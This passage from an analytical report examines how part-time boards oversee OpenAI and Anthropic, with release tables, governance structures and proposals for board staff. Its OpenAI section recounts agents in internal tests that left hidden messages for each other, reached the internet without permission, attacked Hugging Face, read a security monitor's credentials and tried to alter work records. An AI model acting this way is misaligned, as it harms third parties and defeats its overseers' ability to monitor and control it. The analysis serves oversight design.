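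No court has yet tested these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, the most useful fact about the committee would be how many of those incidents it heard about, and when. Its chair's right to receive the same information as the company's directors does not guarantee that it heard about any, because managers may consider an incident too minor to report to the company's board.

Employees could fill that gap if they felt safe doing so. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and they wrote to the committee the following week. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. All three deny leaking to the press and say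 they followed the rules as they understood them, though they accept that the rules on outside collaboration were still developing.

This is their account, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who works on safety. The letter at least shows that employees know whom to write to. But these three wrote it after losing their jobs, when they had less to fear, and directors need to hear from current employees. The committee could ask for the evidence behind the dismissals and then tell the remaining staff what they are free to report, neither of which requires a view on AI alignment.

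### Authority, hours, staff or information?

A lack of formal authority seems to be the least serious limit on the committee's oversight of releases. The committee can stop the release of a model that meets every threshold, and by its chair's account it has obtained delays without conflict. Authority is a greater concern for training and internal tests, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much power the committee has over them. It would also be a concern if a delay threatened the company's survival or its plans to list its shares, because the board's overlapping directors would have to back the committee against a business they also help to run.

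How much members' hours matter depends on the help they have. If the 80 alleged incidents all happened in one year and a member spent two hours on each, the work would take 160 hours, more than the 118 a year that the earlier time budget allowed for safety. If an analyst summarized each incident in a page that took ten minutes to read, the member could read all 80 summaries in about 13 hours and have time to investigate the worst cases properly.

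Lack of information probably limits the committee most. Its members cannot delay a test they have not heard about, however much time they have. Having their own staff would help most with this, provided the staff could read the company's incident records directly instead of waiting for managers to choose what to pass on. The Foundation's board already has the final say on what resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, so its directors could ask for both the staff and the access at their next meeting.

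## Board calendars and model releases: OpenAI in 2026

The Safety and Security Committee's members have other jobs, while OpenAI trains and tests models all year. Sceptics argue that boards ordinarily meet too rarely to keep up with developers. OpenAI's release dates give a rough measure of this gap, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 helps show whether more frequent meetings would have made a difference.

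### Nine releases in eleven months

endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions, lists the models that OpenAI has made generally available to software developers. The table takes from it OpenAI's full-size general-purpose models since December 2025. Since July these have been the models named Sol and the more capable Astra. The table leaves out voice, image and smaller models, and versions adapted from a model already on sale. It includes GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as the first to combine coding with general-purpose abilities.

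OpenAI does not publish its boards' meeting dates, so the last two columns compare each release date with a hypothetical schedule of board meetings on the 15th of January, April, July and October.

| Released | Model | Days since previous release | Next imaginary meeting | Days until meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – | 15 January | 35 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 56 | 15 April | 69 |
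| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 April | 41 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 49 | 15 July | 83 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 15 July | 6 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 15 October | 42 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 19 | 15 October | 23 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 15 October | 16 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 49 | 15 January 2027 | 59 |

The median gap between releases was 49 days and the average was 43. OpenAI's release index lists the same dates for July to September, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) confirms the November date.

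In each full interval between hypothetical quarterly board meetings, OpenAI released two or three models. If every meeting had been a month earlier, the range would have been one to three. If each model had waited for the next meeting, the average delay would have been 42 days, about as long as the average gap between releases. A company racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept that delay. A board that meets quarterly would in practice have to approve models before testing was complete, approve them after launch, or leave the decision to someone else.

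Most large companies' boards meet more often, though. S&P 500 boards average 7.1 meetings a year, or one every 51 days, which is close to OpenAI's median gap between releases. A committee can also meet when a model is ready instead of on fixed dates, and Zico Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's does.

The workload also looks manageable. A safety committee member might have 118 hours a year. If each review took a member six hours, as assumed earlier for a disputed test result, nine reviews would take 54 of those hours. Including the smaller, chat, coding and cybersecurity versions on endoflife.date's list brings the total to 16 launch dates, or one every 23 days on average. Reviewing all 16 would take 96 hours and leave 22 for everything else, so a committee should decide in advance which launches need a full review.

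### What the release dates leave out

A single release can happen in stages. OpenAI gave some users a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release on 9 July. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but announced GPT-6 for everyone on ChatGPT only on 7 October. A committee that approves a release has to specify which stage it is approving, because giving millions more people access can change the risk even if the model stays the same.

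Models also change after launch. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on two of its settings, and by mistake reduced it on a third. It restored the third setting 25 days later, on 4 February. Less reasoning probably made the model weaker rather than more dangerous, but the mistake shows that a released model can change by accident. In February, March and May, OpenAI also updated the versions that most people use for everyday chat.

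A change in safeguards can matter more than a new version number. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an experiment, run after the attack, that measured how often a model would break into systems outside its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A committee that has approved a model with those protections therefore knows little about how safe the same model is without them. It should ask OpenAI to report when anyone weakens or removes a safeguard, even if no new model comes out.

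Some models are never released. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months before GPT-6.2 came out, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Companies also build research models that they never plan to sell, and these can do harm while staff test or use them. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner told Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that the public needs to see how companies use their own AI internally, not just how they test it before release.

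OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses internally. But the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and European Union rules, mostly covers models released to outsiders. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can face penalties under California law for violating the Frontier Governance Framework. The state can therefore enforce that framework more directly than the Preparedness Framework, which covers internal models more fully.

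### Who knew what before the attack

Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also says that OpenAI set the scope to that week. The warnings in May and June were outside that period.

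| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Imaginary board meeting | – |
| 12 May | An AI agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal server, which becomes a message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server without permission | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
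| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious activity | On-call staff link it to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board, but advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4 July | The server crashes | From 5 July, incident responders, who find evidence that someone had taken control of the server |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume on a rebuilt server | The leaders of the response, who do not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered |
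| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 15 July | Imaginary board meeting | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | Staff read the news, but do not yet suspect OpenAI's agents |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role | Security staff, then senior executives |

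On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time.

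The events from the first message to the end of the attack fall between the hypothetical April and July meetings. The July meeting would have fallen two days after the attack ended and five days before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. At that meeting, the directors could have learned at most that staff had repaired a damaged server after some worrying activity.

OpenAI had useful information about the agents' activity, but different groups held different parts of it. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May. The on-call staff had connected the message board to an evaluation eight days before responders began investigating the crash. Neither finding gave the leaders of the July response a clear picture of what the agents were doing. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but says in the summary it published the same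 day that they "should have".

Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight, since on-call staff see many alerts that come to nothing. But forbidden internet access was a reason to stop and investigate, even if staff did not foresee an attack on another company.

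The public record does not show whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about any of this before the attack. Its only documented role came afterward, overseeing the review that OpenAI (2026) announced.

### Why approval at release was too late

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the committee had no launch to approve. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, a month before its agents broke in. The harm came from testing, the stage that produces the evidence for release decisions.

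GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI released it on 9 July, two days before the break-in, but the agents involved were running in internal tests without the public version's protections. If the committee had blocked the release, those tests could have continued.

A committee that reviews every launch could still have learned of the warnings by chance. If the directors had reviewed GPT-5.6 in early July and asked for a list of recent testing incidents, they might have learned about the alert of 27 June and the crash. But the limited preview came earlier, so their review may have finished before either event. Even a well-timed review would have changed a date in the table only if the directors had then halted the tests, which they may not have the power to do. Launch reviews are useful for other reasons, but they would probably not have prevented this attack.

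### Special meetings and delegated authority

Directors can meet by video at a day's notice if someone asks them to. Until the crash, nobody who had seen the warnings seems to have thought them serious enough to ask for a meeting. The best opportunity to call a special meeting came on 5 July, when responders found that someone had taken control of the server. A rule requiring the committee to meet after such a finding and before testing resumes could have delayed the restart on 7 July.

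The delay might have been short. Staff could have told the directors that they had fixed the known flaw, and most boards would have accepted that. The directors would have needed to ask whether anyone had seen agents behave this way before, and then insist that staff check with other teams. A layperson could ask that question, but relying on someone to think of it in an emergency meeting on a holiday weekend would be risky. The alert of 27 June, the crash and the start of the attack each came on a Saturday.

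The board could instead decide in advance who may stop a test and when they must do so. On 27 June the on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation, so they may have needed a rule that required them to stop it. A rule to halt any test in which supposedly isolated agents communicate or reach the internet would have applied in late May, about 46 days before the attack, and again on 27 June, 14 days before it. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation around 20 July. Staff with the authority to enforce such a rule could have stopped it nearly eight weeks sooner by acting in May, or more than three weeks sooner by acting on 27 June.

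Engineers would have to write the trigger, because directors would not know which behaviour to look for. Directors would have to make sure that a trigger exists and that the person applying it does not answer to the team running the test. They would also have to protect that person when a stop proves unnecessary, since Boeing's employees had reason to doubt that they could slow production without being punished.

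OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations after the crash and repaired the server, but agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart. The rule therefore has to cover restarting as well as stopping. Before a restart, someone independent of the test should confirm that staff know what the agents were doing and have checked for earlier signs of it. 7 July is the date in the table that this condition would most likely have changed. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

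Staff should also report decisions not to stop a test. If their duty covered only tests they had halted, the committee would have heard nothing on 27 June. A short notice within a day, giving the alert, the decision, who made it and why, would let the directors see a pattern forming.

### Automatic stops

OpenAI also has automated monitors that check models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack. The company says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

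An automatic stop would probably have prevented the break-in of 11 July, but this is uncertain because OpenAI tested the monitors on its own past records, after studying the attack and improving them to catch that kind of behaviour. They may do less well on new kinds of behaviour. Monitoring had already led to quick action in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

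False alarms are the main drawback of letting monitors stop tests. If OpenAI ran a million tests a month and its monitors wrongly stopped one in 100,000, staff would face ten needless stops a month. That is tolerable if each takes an hour to clear, but disruptive if each takes a week. Staff under pressure would then be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive. The safety committee should therefore approve any such change and receive monthly counts of stops, false alarms and overrides.

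The monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. On 19 July, agents read stored credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter records of the agents' work, but that these did not affect what its monitors ultimately saw. Still, the system that ends a test should run where the agents in that test cannot reach it.

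An automatic stop suits a part-time board because it does not depend on directors acting in time. Directors still have to find out why the stop happened and make sure the restart is safe. A duty to report every serious stop to the committee gives them the chance to do both, and keeps managers from treating repeated stops as a nuisance to engineer away.

### Meeting frequency or missing warnings?

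Meeting monthly instead of quarterly would not have given a board any more chances to intervene. Between the sighting in late May and the attack, a board that met on the 15th of every month would have met only on 15 June, and a quarterly board that met in March, June, September and December would have met on the same day. Trustees who meet weekly, as Anthropic's do, would have had six or seven chances, but they would have learned of the forbidden internet access only if the team that saw it had told someone outside the team.

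On OpenAI's account, the main obstacle to board oversight was that warnings did not reach the directors. A call to the committee's chair in late May would have given them more than six weeks to ask questions, enough even for people with other jobs. Speed became the main obstacle only after testing resumed on 7 July. The attack began four days later, and by then only staff or an automatic system could be relied on to act in time.

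That conclusion would change if the committee had heard about the problems in May or June and let testing continue. The directors would then have misjudged a warning they received, and better reporting would not have been enough. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date the committee first learned of each warning.

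## Anthropic: a board committee and an outside trust

Anthropic relies on two part-time bodies for oversight: a safety and risk committee of its seven-seat board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees sit outside the company and elect directors to that board. Anthropic described both in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading. Unlike OpenAI, whose safety committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, Anthropic has no nonprofit parent.

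### A committee of two

In October the committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Narasimhan has been chief executive of Novartis, the Swiss drug company, since 2018. He is a physician and previously ran drug development there, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That experience is closer to a safety committee's work than most corporate careers, because a drug company also has to decide whether test results justify a release. But a regulator then checks the drug company's decision, and neither man is known for technical work on AI.

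Narasimhan's job is a concern because directors monitor less well when trouble at their main employer distracts them, and nobody can easily cover for him on a committee of two. If the committee follows Delaware's default voting rules for boards, both members must attend and agree before it can decide anything. Either member could then hold back a model if Anthropic needs the committee's approval to release it, but could prevent a halt if the committee's only power is to order one.

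Press coverage of the prospectus does not make clear which of these applies, and it does not cover the committee's charter, how often it meets, what its members are paid, or whether they have their own staff or advisers. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic may have an internal rule on this. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can cite a signed agreement with a state attorney general. Anthropic's committee does not appear to have changed members since the listing.

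### Who fills the seventh seat

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust chooses. Stokel-Walker writes that it appoints four of the seven and that the founders' votes decide the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted rewrite of a CTV News report, reports that the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three. In that account, the trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person.

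The accounts are consistent if the seventh director counts as one of the trust's four but needs that consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi writes that the trust's directors make up a majority, "except one of those seats is trickier", so the more complicated account is probably right.

The nominating committee makes the trust weaker than its number of board seats suggests. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Reuters reports that the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption. Anthropic has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and also chairs the board, according to Financial Express. The exemption therefore lets a founder help decide who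 becomes the trust's fourth director.

The trust's appointees have barely held a working majority so far. When the trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now held most of the seats. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in October, according to the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and November coverage of the prospectus named only six directors.

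The trust chose three of the six directors: Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The others are the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected before the listing. Under the corporate charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, the trust's three directors can lose an ordinary vote even when they vote together.

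OpenAI's outside directors were in a similar position in November 2023, with three votes on a board of six. That month, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen to them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then the general counsel, told them it could not. He had a point, because the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him. But that also makes it harder for the trust to stop a chief executive who is taking dangerous risks. And no share structure can keep employees from leaving if they object to the board's actions, which is what defeated OpenAI's directors.

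### The trustees and what they hear

The trust has five seats, four of them filled. At least two trustees also run other organisations. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

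*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 introduction to the trust, listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. One of the first five trustees was Paul Christiano, who now serves on OpenAI's committee. None of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance skill may be enough for choosing directors, since trustees can judge whether a candidate is persistent and independent, but it is a weaker qualification for judging evidence about a model.

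Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the company's board chose the original five. The fifth seat is vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would weaken that incentive.

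According to press accounts that originate with the Financial Times, the trustees meet every week, hold regular sessions with the company's leaders and get advance notice of launches. Anthropic's documents support part of this. In April 2026 Anthropic amended its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to require regular briefings for the trust. Its charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The examples given are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An ordinary launch is not among them, so advance notice of launches may depend on custom, which managers could neglect when they are busy.

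### Which risk reports need approval

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes Risk Reports, which set out the dangers its models pose and why it continues to develop and deploy them. Most public information about who must approve these reports comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The board and the trust must both approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. A third party must review a report if Anthropic considers it "significantly redacted" and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar.

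Both rules depend on how the company classifies its own report. If managers conclude, without any comparison to competitors, that a model is safe enough, they don't need the trustees' approval. The April amendment partly closes this gap by letting the trust request an outside review of Risk Reports and veto the reviewers Anthropic selects. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has sections on selecting reviewers and on their access.

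The veto lets trustees guard against a conflict of interest like that of Silicon Valley Bank's consultants. They could ask about a reviewer's earlier work for Anthropic without knowing any machine learning. The power to request a review is less certain, since Anthropic might be able to refuse.

Trustees also have to know how to use a review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Lay trustees could ask whether a better method would lead to the same conclusion, but they would need help from someone who understood both methods to judge the answer.

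Version 3 of the policy has made the overseers' job harder. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that it abandoned Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Part-time overseers can check whether staff obeyed a firm rule, but under version 3 they have to decide whether the company's reasons for continuing are good enough, which is much closer to what sceptics think they cannot do.

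### The founders' votes

| Decision | Who makes it | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Three board seats | The trust | Elects and removes the directors |
| Seventh board seat | The trust and the nominating committee | Nominates, but needs the committee's consent |
| Three other board seats | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | None |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Only through the directors it elects |
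| Releasing a model | Unclear from the prospectus | Briefings, and approval of some Risk Reports |
| Reviewing a Risk Report from outside | Anthropic selects the reviewer | Can request a review and reject the reviewer |
| Daily management and strategy | Managers, under the board | Advice |

The last row is based on *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy.

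The founders' 50.1% comes from a single special share owned by a company that the seven co-founders run together, each with one vote. By the share counts in the prospectus, they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic's stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, which would not reduce their votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Such a split over safety could therefore hand the decision to investors, who have the most to lose financially from a delay.

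In the filing, Anthropic justifies this control by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They may well be, but five of them, like the two Amodeis, come from inside the company, and the trust is supposed to be useful when insiders are wrong.

Critics have long suspected that shareholders could also override the trust itself. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic would have published the trust agreement if the details were reassuring. That inference is shaky, because companies keep many harmless contracts private. But the missing percentages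 matter. If the founders' share counted as it does in ordinary votes, they would need a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold and four-fifths to reach 90%.

The agreement was still private in early October. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Non-founder employees hold a separate class of shares with votes on certain protected matters, allocated mostly according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. The check on the founders therefore depends partly on people who work for them.

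Anthropic answers that the trust is an experiment and that few people get such a structure right at the first attempt. It says the required supermajorities rise as the trust gains power, so changes become harder as the stakes increase. It never expected the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their role is to make sure that directors have reasons to weigh the public interest when a decision could have extreme consequences. More recently, Anthropic (2026) described a larger role for the trust, calling it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

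The trust can elect three of the board's seven directors without anyone's consent and reject the company's choice of reviewer, so "powerless" is too strong. But it cannot be sure of winning a board majority for a decision the founders oppose, and it would struggle to keep its powers if founders and employees united against it.

### Decisions the trust has changed

All of the trust's publicly known decisions are appointments. Dario Amodei has cited the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of a costly choice made for safety, but he presented it as the company's choice, so it is not evidence that the trustees insisted on it. For OpenAI's committee, there is at least sworn testimony from its chair about two delays.

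Some of the trust's influence may be invisible, since managers may drop plans they expect the trustees to dislike. Directors appointed by the trust may also challenge Amodei more than directors who owe him their seats, though the ministers' appointees on the Israeli boards seldom opposed the chief executive.

### Does meeting weekly solve the time problem?

Weekly meetings shorten the wait for bad news. A warning that arises on a random day would reach a weekly meeting after three or four days on average, but would take nearly four weeks to reach a board that meets seven times a year. At three hours a week, including reading, a trustee would spend 156 hours a year on the work, more than the 118 hours available to a safety committee member in the earlier time budget. A trustee also has no audit or pay committee to attend.

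The trustees still learn most of what they know from Anthropic's managers, however often they meet. According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators even if its competitors do not. If those evaluators could speak directly to the trustees, they could use the weekly meeting to report anything that managers had left out.

Acting on a warning is slower, because the trustees have to work through the board. They can call a director the same day, and a persuasive call may be enough. If the director disagrees, all they can do is remove that person, which would leave the trust with two directors against three until it found a replacement. Kreps's seat had been empty for about six months when Anthropic listed its shares, and OpenAI released five full-size models in that time. Much of the delay therefore now comes in acting on a danger rather than in hearing about it. A list of candidates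 who are ready to serve and already accepted by the nominating committee for the seventh seat could cut that delay from months to days.

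## Proposals for professional directors, Board 3.0 and board staff

Anthropic's trustees meet every week and still depend on managers for most of what they know. Law professors, governance researchers and AI evaluators have proposed other ways to strengthen part-time overseers, by giving them more time, expertise or information, or better reasons to challenge a chief executive. Some of these proposals improve one of these but weaken another.

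### Directing companies as a full-time job

In 1991 the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman proposed in the *Stanford Law Review* that pension funds and other large investors recruit a corps of professional directors. Each would sit on about six boards and have no other job, which would leave more time for board work. Investors would choose these directors and decide whether they kept their seats, so the directors would gain little by pleasing a chief executive.

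The gain in time has since shrunk. A professional director who divides a 2,000-hour working year among six companies gives each about 333 hours, and ordinary American directors now report more than 300. A professional who gave each company 1,000 hours could serve only two, and would depend more on each. If all seats paid equally, a director with two seats who fell out with one company would lose half their income, compared with a sixth for a director with six. A full-time director of a single company could lose all of it, and would also spend every working day among the managers under review. Management can therefore capture full-time directors more easily, unless somebody else controls their pay and reappointment.

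Investors would be a poor choice to select professional directors at an AI developer, because a delay costs them money, while much of the harm it prevents would fall on outsiders. OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust could choose the directors instead. Finding enough suitable boards for each professional director would be harder. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies. A professional who had learned to oversee OpenAI would generally be unable to serve on Anthropic's board too, and would have to spend the rest of the year on the boards of companies where that knowledge was less useful.

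### Electing a firm to the board

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, also law professors, would let shareholders elect a firm to do the directors' work, much as companies hire a firm to audit their accounts. They set out the idea in a 2014 article and in their book *Outsourcing the Board* (2018). Such a firm could send an accountant to examine the accounts and a machine-learning specialist to examine a disputed test, so a company would no longer have to find every skill in ten or so individuals. The proposal addresses directors' lack of time and expertise. It also changes their motive, since the firm would have a reputation to protect across many clients.

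The firm would also want to keep each client, especially if it hoped to sell that client other services. Bainbridge and Henderson argue that one firm is easier to hold to account than a group of part-timers who can each blame the others. That is plausible for the board as a whole, but outsiders might never learn which of the firm's employees had dismissed a warning.

Large American companies have not appointed firms as directors, because Delaware requires directors to be natural persons. A safety committee could get some of the benefit today by hiring a firm as its permanent adviser. The directors would keep their votes and legal duties, and could replace the firm without an election.

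### Board 3.0

Gilson later worked on a different design with Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) describes an older model, Board 1.0, in which directors mainly advised managers, and today's model, Board 2.0, in which part-time independent directors monitor them. Because those directors depend on managers for information, Gilson and Gordon object to the usual response to a scandal, which is to demand still more of the boards that have just failed. Their examples are the American reforms after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the 2008 financial crisis.

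Board 3.0 borrows from private equity firms, which buy companies and put their own people on the boards. A revised version of the proposal, *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2020), describes those directors as "thickly informed", "heavily resourced" and "intensely interested". They can draw on their firm's analysts, and they have a lot of money at stake. A public company would keep its existing directors and recruit others to sit on a strategy review committee, as Debevoise's *European Funds Comment* (2019) explains. The new directors would have their own analysts, so they could test management's plans without relying on management's figures. Gilson and Gordon suggest that private equity firms could also buy stakes in public companies and press for the change.

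The evidence from private equity is favourable but weak. Debevoise cites research by Viral Acharya, Conor Kehoe and Michael Reyner, who interviewed twenty British chairs and chief executives with experience of both private equity and public company boards. Most thought private equity boards added more value. Non-executive directors on those boards spent an average of 54 days a year on the role, compared with 19 at public companies. In a survey reported in McKinsey's *How public-company boards can thrive by adopting private equity practices*, 47% of private equity-backed boards said they had a very high impact on value creation, against 11% of public company boards. The directors were rating their own boards, and McKinsey sells advice to companies that want to improve. Private equity firms also change a company's debt, ownership and executive pay, so good results may have little to do with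 the board.

Value for owners is also the wrong measure for a safety committee. Atul Gupta and colleagues studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, and estimated that the purchase raised short-stay patients' risk of dying within 90 days by about a tenth. The study was not about boards, but it shows that customers can be harmed even when owners watch a company closely. If an on-time launch raised an AI developer's share price by 5%, a director with $10 million in its shares would gain $500,000, which is more than the average S&P 500 director earns in a year.

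A safety committee could copy the information and resources of Board 3.0 without the financial stake. But this could still divide the board, because directors with analysts would know far more than the rest. The others might stop asking questions about safety, or resent colleagues who keep delaying products on evidence they have not seen. Giving every director the analysts' written reports would reduce both risks. Board 3.0 appears to have had no formal trial, so nobody knows how often such divisions would arise.

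### Staff who work for the directors

A company can give directors their own analysts without redesigning the board. According to OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief its safety committee on evaluations for major releases, and the committee has no publicly known staff. A staff would directly address the directors' lack of information and save them time. It could also supply expertise if the committee hired people who know how to test models.

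Who hires the staff matters as much as what the staff know. An analyst on loan from the safety team will go back to a manager who decides their next promotion. The committee should therefore appoint the head of its office, set that person's pay and be the only body that can dismiss them. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends similar protection for independent overseers: irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and removal only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook's owner, Meta, may leave up or take down. They have an interest in presenting the board as a success, but they describe it as a work in progress. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations wholly or in part.

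The office below could serve a safety committee of three or four directors. The costs are guesses, and the pay figures include benefits.

| Post or expense | Work | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Head of office | Agrees the agenda with the committee's chair, signs every report, briefs the directors without managers present | $800,000 |
| Two evaluation specialists | Read raw test results, check changes to tests and thresholds, follow training runs | $1,000,000 |
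| Incident analyst | Reads the company's incident records and looks for patterns across teams | $500,000 |
| Lawyer | Hears employees' concerns, records decisions, tracks promises that managers have made | $500,000 |
| Outside specialists | Repeat disputed tests and give second opinions | $1,000,000 |
| Computing, security and travel | | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$4,200,000** |

The company would have to grant the office rights in writing:

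1. It can read incident reports, evaluation results, monitoring alerts and drafts of the safety framework without asking permission each time.
2. It can attend the meetings where managers assess a model's risks.
3. It can speak to any employee in private, and to any outside evaluator.
4. It can call the committee's chair at any hour.

The office does not need its own copies of the models because the specialists can run their tests on the company's systems. Giving five more people access to copies would also increase the risk of theft. The company should log what the staff read, but managers should not be able to use the log to find out who has complained.

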